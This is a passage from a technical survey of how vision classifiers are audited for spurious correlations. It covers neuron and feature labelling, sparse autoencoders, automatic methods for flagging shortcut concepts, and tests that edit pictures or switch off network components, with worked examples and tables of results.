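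By these measures, neurons in vision transformers were less clear than those in ResNets. Most activations in a ResNet can't be negative, so a high value tends to indicate one particular pattern. Transformers often lack this restriction, so a single neuron can mix several concepts. The measurement could also explain part of the difference, because the usual way of cropping examples wasn't available for transformers and the researchers had to approximate it. Narrow networks such as ResNet18 were also more polysemantic, probably because they have fewer neurons to represent concepts. Penalizing activity during training made neurons clearer and less polysemantic.

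### Attributes that occur together

High clarity doesn't guarantee a correct label. If a neuron's top examples all show cats in cardboard boxes, its clarity is high because the images are very similar, but the neuron could be responding to the cats or to the boxes. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show how a neuron for "carton" can get the label "cat". Similarly, a neuron for spiderwebs can get the label "spider".

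Their remedy is to have the program pair each top example with the most similar picture among those that activate the neuron less than average. For a cat in a box, this might be a cat on a sofa. An image-text model that writes labels can then look for what the top examples have and the contrasting pictures lack.

The program can also subtract the contrasting picture from the example before choosing a label. If their vectors are $\phi^+$ and $\phi^-$, each of length 1, the adjusted vector is

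$$v = \phi^+ - \gamma\,\langle \phi^+, \phi^-\rangle\,\phi^-$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much to subtract. Suppose the first number in each vector stands for "carton" and the second for "cat". The cat in the box is (0.6, 0.8), so "cat" is the better match. The cat on the sofa is (0, 1). With $\gamma = 1$, the result is (0.6, 0), and the label changes to "carton". The full subtraction can also remove part of the right concept if the two concepts have something in common, so a smaller $\gamma$ may work better.

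Bouanani and colleagues report that contrasting pictures made labels more accurate and more specific. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, obtained more mixed results. They had GPT-4.1, a language model that also accepts images, label features of sparse autoencoders. For each feature, the model then received only the label and up to 200 new pictures, half of which activated the feature, and had to predict which ones did. The table shows the F1 score (in percent), which penalises both false positives and missed pictures. Guessing scores about 50.

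| Contrasting pictures | Computer-generated faces | Tissue samples | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random pictures with low activation | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Similar real pictures (better of two methods) | 59.7 | 64.1 | 61.8 |
| Generated pairs | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

An image generator made each generated pair by drawing two versions of a picture that were meant to differ only in the feature. This worked best for faces, where a hat or glasses can be added or removed. It is much less clear what a satellite image of open water should look like without the water. Even for faces, the advantage was small, and it disappeared when another model, Qwen3-VL, wrote the labels.

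Using similar real pictures for contrast worked worse than using no contrasting pictures, which appears to contradict Bouanani and colleagues. The two groups chose similar pictures in different ways and used different tests, so the results aren't directly comparable. Meissen and colleagues suspect that real pictures that differ in only one respect are rare. ImageNet's validation set does have cartons without watermarks, which helps an auditor who wants to separate cartons from watermarks.

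### What the top examples leave out

Even perfectly chosen contrasts can't help if the top examples don't represent what the neuron usually does. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, show this by planting a correlation in the training data of a network that recognises white shapes on a black background. In about 60% of the training pictures, the shape's position revealed what it was, with squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right.

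The six pictures that most activated the output neuron for "square" all showed large squares and did not reveal that position mattered. The researchers then took six random pictures with activations near zero. Three showed other shapes on the left, one showed a square on the left, and two showed squares elsewhere. The network apparently treated "on the left" as weak evidence for a square. Six pictures are only an illustration, but the researchers saw the same pattern with stronger and weaker correlations.

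Meissen and colleagues found that the images that activate a feature most strongly can be unrepresentative of what it detects. One of their features responds to unusually pale tissue, but the images that activate it most may be empty slides. For tissue and satellite images, labels were best when the examples came from a wide range of activations. For tissue, random examples from above the 40th percentile of the active images scored 69.9%, compared with 63.6% for the most extreme examples. For satellite images, the best threshold was the 50th percentile, which scored 71.2% compared with 65.0%. The best threshold for faces was higher, perhaps because a controlled set of artificial images contains few atypical images. It was the 80th or 90th percentile, depending on which model wrote the labels.

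The true concept may also be missing from the pictures, as with the *Star Wars* neuron in CLIP. A larger collection makes this less likely. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that CLIP-Dissect's labels for a ResNet-50 became more accurate as the number of pictures grew from 100 to 50,000, though this is based on a few examples.

The list of possible labels can have gaps too. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota et al., 2026) fills some of them by inventing new labels. A language model proposes a phrase, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the program measures how strongly they activate the neuron. The language model then uses the results to propose a better phrase, and the cycle normally runs ten times. For one neuron, this changed the label from "pool table" to "weightlifting". On average, a new phrase scored higher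 than every label in the starting list, ImageNet's class names, for 25% of neurons. The search can still fail if it starts too far from the right label, as it did for a feature related to graduation clothes.

The blind spots of the image-text model limit other labelling programs as well as SemanticLens. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in *MICLIP*, where their program places neurons in CLIP's vector space. An image-text model can also pick up a similarity that doesn't matter to the network being audited. For example, Dreyer and colleagues note that the stripes on a zebra and on a striped fish look alike but may have very different roles in a network that has to tell the two animals apart.

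### Testing a label

CoSy, a method by Kopf and colleagues, tests a neuron's label by generating, say, 50 pictures from it and comparing the neuron's activations on them with its activations on ordinary photographs. One score is the AUROC for separating generated pictures from photographs by the neuron's activation. The other is the difference between the average activations, divided by the standard deviation for the photographs. If the generated pictures average 3, and the photographs average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, this second score is 4.

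Output neurons provide a check on the method because their correct labels are the class names. The correct names had average AUROCs of 0.98 or 0.99 in four networks, and random names scored between 0.44 and 0.49. However, the test depends on the quality of the generated pictures. A generator may be unable to depict a rare concept, and abstract concepts such as "white objects" are hard to draw.

Later comparisons have used this test or a variant of it. In Dreyer and colleagues' version, with a ResNet50v2 and ImageNet's class names as the possible labels, INVERT scored 0.80, SemanticLens 0.75 and CLIP-Dissect 0.71, where 1 is the best possible score. With names of objects and their parts as the labels, INVERT fell to 0.28, and SemanticLens led with 0.49. Dreyer and colleagues think cropping the examples helped SemanticLens recognise small parts. Zaigrajew and colleagues blame cropping for the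 poor results of another program, whose crops were often impossible to interpret. The two programs crop differently, so both explanations could be right.

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested labels for 100 neurons in each of six networks. One of their tests was CoSy. For the other, they used an image-text model to rate how well each of a set of real pictures matched a neuron's label, then measured the correlation between those ratings and the neuron's activations.

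| Program | AUROC on generated pictures | Correlation on real pictures |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 |

LINE has an advantage in the first column because it chooses labels by their effect on generated pictures and uses the same generator as the test. Its score dropped with a different generator, but it still beat the others. It also leads in the second column, which involves no generated pictures, but all the correlations there are tiny. A correlation of 0.047 accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in activations. Rating errors must explain some of the rest, but the labels clearly describe only a small part of what the neurons do.

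The two columns differ so much partly because they measure different things. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron that responds to pets is active for the dogs and the cat.

| Label | Share of active pictures that fit the label | Share of fitting pictures that are active | Overlap |
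|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The overlap is the number of pictures that are active and fit the label, divided by the number that are active or fit it. Only this measure singles out "pet", because looking only at the top examples can't rule out "animal" and testing only pictures that fit the label can't rule out "dog".

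Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether the scores from 18 measures fell when half of the correct concept labels were removed at random or extra ones were added. Only five measures passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve. Both of CoSy's scores failed at least one test. CoSy is still useful for catching a label that has nothing to do with the neuron, but a high score doesn't mean that the label covers everything the neuron responds to.

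A label can pass a test that uses only matching images even if the neuron is active for almost everything. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) confirms a label if at least 80% of the web images found for it activate the neuron, and it confirms labels for 32 of 64 neurons. One of these labels is "snowy mountain", for which 95% of the matching images activated the neuron, but so did 52.57% of the other images. If one image in ten showed a snowy mountain, only about 17% of the images that activated the neuron would show one. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) uses a similar measure, the share of generated images that activate the neuron, so a high value should also be checked against unrelated images.

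### Sparse autoencoders as an alternative

If neurons are hard to label because they mix concepts, an auditor can label the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. The autoencoder computes them from a layer's activations $a$:

$$z = \max(0,\ W_e\,a + b_e), \qquad \hat a = W_d\,z + b_d$$

The list $z$ contains the features, and $\hat a$ is the reconstruction of the original activations $a$ from them. Training reduces the difference between $a$ and $\hat a$ while keeping most of the features at zero, either through a penalty or by allowing only a fixed number to be active. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction in the layer. There can be many more features than neurons, so concepts that shared a neuron can each have their own feature.

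Shi and colleagues' results suggest that this matters most for transformers. For each ImageNet class, their program picked the five neurons, or the five features, most closely related to the class name. They set these to zero and measured the percentage-point change in accuracy on that class.

| Network | Five neurons removed | Five features removed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −17.2 | −11.0 |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | −0.04 | −32.0 |
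| CLIP (transformer version) | −1.5 | −17.7 |

In the transformers, the neurons that best matched a class had little effect on that class, so an audit of single neurons could easily miss what the network relies on. In the ResNet, neurons worked better than autoencoder features, so an auditor has less reason to add an autoencoder.

Features can be just as hard to interpret as neurons. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained autoencoders for CLIP with ones with random weights by looking at images that activate rarely active features. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 show clearer concepts, but many in layers 5 and 7 are ambiguous, and the difference from the random ones is not always sharp. This is a visual impression, not a measurement, but an auditor should not assume that every feature represents a concept.

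Meissen and colleagues' scores support the same conclusion. Their best labels for features of the faces scored about 67%. When they applied the same procedure to directions trained to detect known attributes of the faces, the labels scored up to 87.5%, almost as high as the attributes' real names (88.2%). The labelling works well when a component represents something with a name, so much of the error probably comes from components that don't.

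### From a wrong label to a wrong flag

Suppose an auditor checks a carton classifier with "cardboard box" on the valid list, and "cat" and "watermark" on the spurious list. One neuron responds to cardboard and another to watermarks. The first neuron's top examples mostly show cats in boxes, and the second's mostly show boxes with faint lettering. Their similarities to the phrases might be as follows, with 0.25 for the empty prompt in both cases:

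| What the neuron responds to | Cardboard box | Cat | Watermark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardboard | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.18 | Spurious, labelled "cat" |
| Watermarks | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.24 | Valid, labelled "cardboard box" |

The first result is a false alarm. A developer who trusts it and removes the neuron will make the classifier worse at recognising plain boxes. The second is a missed case that will probably stay undetected, because the neuron matches a valid concept and nobody has a reason to look at its examples.

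Generating pictures from the labels would expose both mistakes, since cats without boxes would not activate the first neuron and boxes without lettering would not activate the second. But if the second neuron responded to cardboard as well as watermarks, plain boxes would activate it, so the label "cardboard box" would pass the test and the audit would miss the watermark.

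## Deciding automatically which concepts are spurious

In the audits described so far, a person decides whether a concept is spurious, by listing concepts beforehand or looking at the examples afterwards. Singla and Feizi (2021) organised this judgement on a large scale in *Salient ImageNet*. They call a feature *core* if it is always part of the object, and *spurious* if it tends to appear with the object but isn't part of it.

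For each class, a program picked the five neurons that contributed most to the class score on average. Five crowd workers then looked at the pictures that activated each neuron most, with the relevant area highlighted, and decided by majority vote whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. For 232 ImageNet classes, the workers judged 160 of 1,160 neurons to be spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extends this to all 1,000 classes and reports 630 spurious cases out of 5,000, spread over 357 classes. Singla and Feizi warn that the procedure may miss cues with no specific location in the picture, such as gender.

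Human labelling can be quick. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022), one researcher looked at ten directions per class instead of the five neurons used by Singla and Feizi. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained across 233 classes. One was the bird feeder for "hummingbird", which Singla and Feizi's approach had missed because the top five neurons all picked out similar pictures.

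For everyday objects, an automatic rule would therefore save at most about two days of one person's work. It is more useful when there are too many components to inspect, or when nobody knows the subject well enough to judge them. Four methods from 2026 replace most of the person's verdict with a calculation.

### Concept circuits

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng treat a concept as a likely shortcut if a vision transformer relies on it to predict a class but the concept seldom appears with that class in varied pictures.

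They first train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each layer of a transformer has one part that moves information between patches and another, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), that processes each patch separately. The transcoder turns the MLP's input $x^l$ at layer $l$ into a sparse list of features $z^l$. It then predicts the MLP's output from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

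$$z^l = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}^l x^l), \qquad \hat y^l = \sum_{l' \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{l'\to l} z^{l'}$$

The function $\phi$ sets weak features to zero. Every feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and decoder vectors, which determine what it adds to later layers. The link from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ measures how well the two match, summed over the layers between them:

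$$w_{s\to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l},\ W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

The program calculates the link between two features from the transcoder's weights, without using any images. But two features that are almost never active together can have a large link by accident, so the program multiplies each link by the share of cases in which both are active.

To audit a class, the program finds the feature with the most influence on the class score and measures how often each earlier feature is active alongside it in pictures of the class. The pictures come from ImageNet, LVIS and Visual Genome, to avoid the bias of any single source. If an earlier feature is strongly linked to the most influential one, the program counts it as causal when the two are often active together and as spurious when they rarely are.

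Suppose the feature for wheels has a raw link of 0.5 to "freight car" and the two are active together 60% of the time. For graffiti, the raw link is 6 and the share is 5%. For simplicity, we use the same share for both steps. Both adjusted links are then 0.3, but only graffiti is rare enough to count as spurious. A rare concept therefore needs a very large raw link to stand out after the adjustment, but the researchers distrust large raw links between features that are rarely active together.

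#### Do the links matter?

Chen and colleagues tested the links on 50 random ImageNet classes. For each class, they replaced the activations of ten concepts with their averages and measured the model's accuracy. DINO is a model trained on unlabelled images.

| How they chose the ten concepts | CLIP | DINO | ViT trained on ImageNet labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts replaced | 60 | 76 | 70 |
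| At random | 66 | 73 | 66 |
| Co-activation alone | 50 | 72 | 62 |
| Raw links | 48 | 67 | 60 |
| Adjusted links | 22 | 62 | 44 |

The adjusted links clearly find concepts that matter to the model. But the result would look the same if all ten concepts were valid, so it does not test the rule for calling a concept spurious.

The evidence for that rule comes from two classes. The program flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", both of which Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported. This agreement is weak evidence because these were two of the most prominent examples in the earlier work, so the researchers knew what a good answer would look like. They don't show results for the other 231 classes in which Neuhaus and colleagues found spurious features. They also don't count how many harmless concepts the rule flags, and a rule that flagged a large share of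 all features would probably include the bird feeders too.

The earlier finding has stronger support of its own, because Neuhaus and colleagues collected real photographs of feeders and red flowers, without any hummingbirds, that four classifiers labelled "hummingbird". These photographs are good evidence about hummingbirds, but they don't show that the new rule would work on a class nobody has examined.

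The rule also assumes that spurious concepts are rare in the pooled pictures. Feeders fit this assumption, since one is fully visible in about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird training pictures. Water under a ship is common in almost any collection, so the rule would probably count it as causal. The rule could also wrongly flag a valid feature as spurious if it is rarely visible, such as the cargo inside a freight car with open doors.

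### Correcting the model's mistakes

Vitry and colleagues look for spurious concepts in a classifier's errors. If the classifier fails to recognise a waterbird, the usual watery background may be missing, since the bird itself is still in the picture. If it mistakes a landbird for a waterbird, the background is a likely cause.

The program cuts patches from pictures that the model assigns to a class and collects the model's activations for them in a matrix $A$, with one row per patch. It then approximates $A \approx UW^\top$, where $U$ and $W$ have no negative entries. Each column of $W$ is a concept direction, and each row of $U$ records how much of each concept a patch contains. The researchers used ten concepts per class for photographs.

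For each misclassified picture, the program works out how the activations $a$ would have to change to reduce the error $L$, and takes one step of size $d$ in that direction:

$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L$$

The model itself stays the same. The program breaks down $a$ and $a'$ into concepts and records which ones are active before and after the step. If $p$ is the share of false negatives in which a concept is active, and $q$ is the share of false positives, the concept's bias score is

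$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}) + (q_{\text{before}} - q_{\text{after}})\big]$$

A spurious concept should appear when the step corrects a false negative and disappear when it corrects a false positive. Here is an invented audit of "waterbird", with ten errors of each kind:

| Concept | Active in missed waterbirds, before → after | Active in landbirds called waterbirds, before → after | Score |
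|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | 1 → 9 | 9 → 2 | (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75 |
| Bird's head | 7 → 9 | 3 → 2 | (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15 |

Vitry and colleagues flag concepts that score above 0.55, so the program would flag the sea and leave the head alone.

#### Identification rates

They used three datasets in which the shortcut matched the label in 95% of the training pictures. Coloured MNIST gives each handwritten digit its own colour. Waterbirds places birds on land or water backgrounds, and CelebA contains celebrities' faces, with blond hair as the label and gender as the shortcut. To see whether the program had flagged the right concepts, the researchers tested whether each concept's activity was associated with the known shortcut. These are the results for the two photographic datasets:

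| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts flagged per model | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Flagged concepts with a significant association | 97.7% | 96.9% |
| Other concepts with a significant association | 79.0% | 76.8% |
| Average correlation, flagged concepts | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Average correlation, other concepts | 0.154 | 0.124 |

Of the comparisons for flagged concepts, 98% were significant, but so were 79% of those for other concepts, so the correlations are more informative. On Waterbirds, they are more than twice as strong for flagged concepts, while on CelebA the difference is small. The researchers think patches are poorly suited to gender because it shows in many parts of a face at once.

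For the coloured digits, the program flagged an average of 2.7 to 5.7 concepts per model, depending on the pictures used for the audit. If these counts cover all ten digits, as they appear to, the program missed the colours of several digits. It never flagged the colour of the 9, which was grey.

Vitry and colleagues also used the digits to check for false alarms, testing networks trained on pictures in which colour and digit were unrelated. No concept scored above 0.7, and they conclude that the method does not report biases that aren't there. At their usual threshold of 0.55, however, it flagged 1.4 or 2.1 concepts per network on average. These concepts had almost no correlation with colour.

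#### Suppressing the flagged concepts

Removing the flagged concepts from the activations improved accuracy on the worst-affected group from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds, and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA. Removing random concepts made little difference on average. On the coloured digits, removing the flagged concepts lowered accuracy on the worst-affected group from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%. The researchers suspect that colour and shape are so entangled in these networks that removing one damages the other.

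Chen and colleagues used a similar repair on Waterbirds and got a larger gain, from 48% to 71%. But they first sorted the training pictures by background, which an auditor can do only after discovering that the background matters.

The reasoning behind gradient probes fails when an error has a legitimate cause. If reeds half hide a waterbird, the missing evidence is the bird itself, so a correction may add a valid concept. One flagged concept for "not blond" on CelebA showed only dark hair, which is a valid reason for that answer. Vitry and colleagues believe the concept also encodes some bias but can't say which aspect is responsible.

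Like slice discovery, the method needs enough errors to learn from, so the auditor may have to find or create more difficult pictures first.

### Comparing the top-ranked pictures with the rest

Image-text models often rank pictures by how well they match a phrase, without assigning them to classes. In *SPELUNKA*, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) look for things that are unusually common or rare near the top of such a ranking.

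One model writes a caption for every picture, and a language model extracts the objects, descriptions and settings it mentions. The program merges different names for the same thing, such as "TV" and "television", and drops anything that appears fewer than ten times. It then ranks the pictures for a query and calculates, for each remaining item $e$,

$$\Delta(e) = \text{share of the top } k \text{ pictures with } e \;-\; \text{share of all pictures with } e$$

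Suppose a collection has 2,000 photographs of homes, and the captions of 100 (5%) mention a garden. Among the 200 photographs that best match "home", 40 (20%) have a garden. That is 15 percentage points higher, so the model appears to associate homes with gardens.

To find out whether a gap could be due to chance, the program draws 1,000 new collections from the original one, each the same size and sampled with replacement. It recalculates the gap for each and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In the example, this range would be roughly 10 to 20 points. Parent and colleagues report an item only if the range excludes zero, and for most of their results they also require a gap of at least 5 points. If only 2 of the top 10 photographs had a garden, the gap would still be 15 points, but about one resample in nine would have no gardens at the top, so the range would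 include zero and the item would not be reported. The researchers describe no correction for testing many items at once.

#### Errors in the captions

Captions leave things out and sometimes mention things that aren't there. Suppose the captioning model mentions an item in a share $\alpha$ of the pictures that contain it and a share $\beta$ of those that don't. Parent and colleagues show that, on average,

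$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = (\alpha - \beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

If captions mention 70% of real gardens and wrongly mention a garden in 10% of the other pictures, a true gap of 15 points shrinks to 9. Its direction stays the same as long as $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$.

That result holds on average, and a single audit may deviate from it. The researchers also prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the deviation is no larger than

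$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\tfrac{1}{k}+\tfrac{1}{n}\Big)\ln\tfrac{4}{\delta}}$$

where $n$ is the number of pictures in the collection. For 200 top pictures out of 2,000 and a 95% guarantee, $\epsilon$ is 11 points. The expected gap of 9 points in the example is too small for the guarantee, and so is anything near the 5-point minimum. The bound is cautious, so smaller gaps may still be real.

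A more basic problem is that the proof assumes captions have the same error rates throughout the collection. Suppose 20% of both the top 200 pictures and the others contain a garden, but captions mention 90% of the gardens in the top pictures and only 50% of those elsewhere, perhaps because gardens are easier to see in the top pictures. The observed gap is then about 7 points, although the true gap is zero. Three captioning models gave similar results in the researchers' tests, which is reassuring, but all three could make the same mistakes.

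#### Tests on known and unknown associations

In the most convincing test, Parent and colleagues planted an artifact by turning a random half of a set of television photographs black and white. They then searched the set for "expensive" with a version of CLIP. None of the top 20 pictures was black and white, and the program ranked this absence as the strongest association. The chance of getting no black-and-white pictures in 20 random draws is about one in a million.

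The researchers also searched a collection of faces for "person". In one model, AIMV2, captions mentioned an Asian woman 18.7 points more often among the top pictures than overall, an Asian man 16.9 points more often, and smiling 12.3 points more often. Since every picture shows a person, none of these should affect the ranking. They then checked 15 associations from several models on a second collection of faces, and 14 went in the same direction. Their sizes were less stable, and only 8 of the 15 would have reached 5 points in the second collection.

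Parent and colleagues also used each picture's similarity to 16 of the reported items to predict whether the model would rank it in the top 5%. The average AUROC over six queries was 0.93, compared with 0.79 for an adapted version of Domino. The items therefore describe what the model ranks highly, but valid items can do that as well as spurious ones. If a search for "TV" favours photographs with a large, clearly visible screen, the program will report the screen. They acknowledge that the program measures frequency and doesn't assess whether an association is relevant or harmful.

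### Grading explanations with a language model

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) use a language model to assess relevance. They first look for small sets of concepts that determine a prediction. An *abductive* explanation is a minimal set that preserves the prediction when the program erases every other concept. A *contrastive* explanation is a minimal set whose removal changes the prediction.

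Suppose a classifier recognises a ship, and the vocabulary consists of "boat", "sea" and "harbour". "Boat" is enough for the prediction by itself, while "sea" and "harbour" are enough only together, so the abductive explanations are {boat} and {sea, harbour}. Changing the prediction requires changing at least one concept in each, so the contrastive explanations are {boat, sea} and {boat, harbour}. An auditor should worry about {sea, harbour}, because it means the classifier can predict "ship" without the concept "boat".

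#### Erasing a concept

The program translates the classifier's activations into CLIP's vector space with a linear map, erases concepts there, and translates the result back so that the rest of the classifier can make its prediction. The researchers tried three ways of erasing. Their own method makes the smallest change that sets the erased concepts' scores to zero and leaves the other scores as they were:

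$$r = z - C\,G^{+}(C^\top z - t), \qquad G = C^\top C$$

Here $z$ is the picture's vector, the columns of $C$ are the concept vectors, $t$ lists the desired scores, and $G^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $G$, which acts as an inverse even when some concepts overlap completely. Suppose the vector for "sea" is (1, 0), the vector for "boat" is (0.6, 0.8) and the picture is (1, 1). The scores are 1 for "sea" and 1.4 for "boat". Subtracting the "sea" vector gives (0, 1) and lowers the "boat" score to 0.8, because the two concepts overlap. The formula gives (0, 1.75), which keeps the "boat" score at 1.4.

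The vocabularies contained 150 to 300 concepts, and 300 concepts have $2^{300}$ possible subsets. To make the search manageable, the researchers assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the classifier away from its original prediction. When they restored random concepts to abductive explanations, the prediction stayed the same between 53% and 99% of the time, depending on the type of prediction. Some of the sets they call sufficient therefore preserve the prediction only with certain combinations of the other concepts. They prove that contrastive explanations don't depend on this assumption.

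#### Plausible, partly plausible or implausible

For each type of prediction, the language model Gemini 3 Pro classifies every concept in the vocabulary as relevant or irrelevant. An explanation is fully plausible if all the concepts present in it are relevant and all the absent ones are irrelevant. It is implausible if all the present concepts are irrelevant and all the absent ones are relevant, and partly plausible otherwise. For example, one explanation for CLIP's "ship" predictions consisted of boat, sausage, wreck and sea. If Gemini classifies only sausage as irrelevant, the other three concepts are valid and the explanation is partly plausible.

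Canizales and colleagues graded explanations for CLIP, ResNet18 and VGG19 on everyday photographs and satellite images. CLIP generally had the highest share of plausible explanations, followed closely by ResNet18. VGG19 had the lowest share and relied on irrelevant concepts more often. Most explanations leaned towards relevant concepts, but a considerable share were only partly plausible.

The researchers caution that VGG19's result may be due to the linear maps rather than to how the network makes decisions. The maps compress its 4,096 activations into 512 numbers in CLIP's space. In one check, the researchers translated pictures' activations into that space and back without erasing anything, then measured how strongly the activations indicated "wings". The value rose from 0.003 to 0.335 for VGG19, but only from 0.111 to 0.184 for ResNet18. The three models also had vocabularies of different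 sizes, and the researchers chose the predictions to explain at random for each model, so the models' results aren't directly comparable.

A low grade can also come from a misleading concept name. The single concepts "fairy" and "coal" were among the most widely applicable explanations for CLIP's predictions of farmland in satellite images. The vector for "fairy" probably also captures some colour or texture, which could be a good reason for the prediction.

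### What people still decide

The four methods define "spurious" differently, so they could disagree about water in pictures of ships. Concept circuits would probably count water as causal because it is so common in those pictures. Gradient probes would flag it if the classifier missed ships in dry dock and mistook other things at sea for ships. *SPELUNKA* would report it only if the top-ranked ships were in water more often than ships in the whole collection. Canizales and colleagues' grade would depend on how Gemini rated water, although they give it as an example of a spurious concept for ships.

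Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, found the same variety in the wider literature. Statisticians call a correlation spurious if it isn't causal, but very few of the machine-learning papers they examined used a formal causal definition. Researchers instead called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, differed from what a person would use, or could cause harm. These criteria can conflict. For example, water may help a classifier find ships in most new photographs and still be irrelevant to what a ship is.

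People choose among these standards and also do much of the preparation. For concept circuits, someone has to choose pictures that are less biased than the training data and name the flagged features. Gradient probes need correct class labels, and Vitry and colleagues set their threshold using datasets whose shortcuts they already knew. An auditor using *SPELUNKA* picks the query and the collection, then judges every association it reports. Canizales and colleagues use Gemini for the judging step, but its answers depend on their instructions and on what it learned from human writing.

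Naming a shortcut correctly doesn't determine what to do about it. In *S²COPE* (2026), a system for describing pictures produced concepts such as "green circular patch" for skin images, without any information about the coloured calibration patches that often accompany benign lesions. To choose which concepts to filter out, the researchers still used labels showing which images had patches.

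## Testing whether the model really uses a flagged concept

A flag is a hypothesis that a concept affects the model's output. To test whether the score for "carton" depends on flagged lettering, for example, the auditor has to change something and measure the output again.

The auditor can add the concept to pictures that lack it, remove it from pictures that have it, show it without the object, or switch off the corresponding component inside the network. These tests measure slightly different things, so their results sometimes differ.

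### Editing the pictures

Adding a concept to images tests whether it raises the model's score for the class. Suppose an auditor lays lettering over 100 pictures of other things, and the average score for "carton" rises by 3. The lettering itself may not explain the whole rise, because the edit also covered part of each object and introduced sharp edges that photographs seldom have. Adding scrambled strokes of the same size instead, as a control, helps to separate these effects. If the strokes raise the score by 2.5, the characters themselves account for only 0.5 of the rise.

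In the watermark experiment by Li, Evtimov and colleagues, ResNet-50 may have lost accuracy across ImageNet partly because the lettering covered parts of the images, but that can't explain why the model became better at recognising cartons.

Generated pictures can look more natural than pasted ones, but they need controls too. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) use generated pictures of one class with an added object that makes ImageNet models predict another class. They also test pictures without the object, to check that the generator's style isn't causing the errors. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) describes a program that changes one latent feature at a time (one number in a compressed description of the picture) and records the effect on the output. A vision-language model then names the change.

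Removing a concept from an image tests whether the model relies on it. When Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the source tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. But how the auditor fills the erased area can affect the result. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that masking an object along its outline still reveals its shape, while masking a whole box around it can hide much of the picture.

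A model may still use a flagged concept even if removing the concept doesn't change the prediction. Suppose a classifier predicts "carton" when the total evidence exceeds 5, and one picture provides 3 from the cardboard, 4 from a watermark and 4 from a web address. Removing either the watermark or the web address lowers the total from 11 to 7, so the label doesn't change. Removing both leaves only 3, so the classifier no longer predicts "carton". An auditor who records scores as well as labels will at least notice the drop from 11 to 7.

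A stricter test is to show the model the concept without the object, which checks whether the concept alone is enough for the prediction. *Corner Cases* (2025) uses ImageNet pictures from which an editing program has removed the object and filled in the background. It measures a ConvNeXt network's accuracy on these pictures to find which classes the network can still predict. Accuracy was among the highest for "snorkel", "bobsled", "volleyball" and "geyser". High accuracy means that the background is enough to predict the class, provided that the edit left no outline or shadow of the object.

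An ImageNet classifier also has to choose one of 1,000 classes even when none of them is in the picture, so it may predict "volleyball" for an empty court only because no other class fits better. Conversely, a model can pass this test and still rely on the concept, because a concept that isn't sufficient alone may decide close cases.

### Switching off the component

An auditor can also leave the picture unchanged and set a component's activation to zero or to its average. If the score for "carton" falls, the score depended on that component in those pictures. This is weaker evidence that the score depended on the concept the auditor named the component after. If a neuron responds to both wheels and watermarks, for example, switching it off removes both signals. Zero may also be a value that the rest of the network has rarely received from that component, and then some of the change in score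 is a reaction to an abnormal input. Using the average reduces this problem.

Backup components can hide the model's reliance. Suppose neurons $a$ and $b$ both detect watermarks, and a later neuron lowers the score for "carton" by

$$\max(0,\ 1 - a - b)$$

On a watermarked picture, both activations are 1 and the penalty is 0. Switching off either $a$ or $b$ alone leaves the penalty at 0, because the other is enough. Only switching off both raises it to 1. An auditor who tests the neurons one at a time would conclude that neither matters, even if they recorded scores.

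Switching off all the flagged components together is therefore more informative, although the audit may have missed some. When Dreyer and colleagues audited a melanoma model, removing the flagged neurons did not strongly reduce its sensitivity to every artifact, but retraining did.

### The "ox" test

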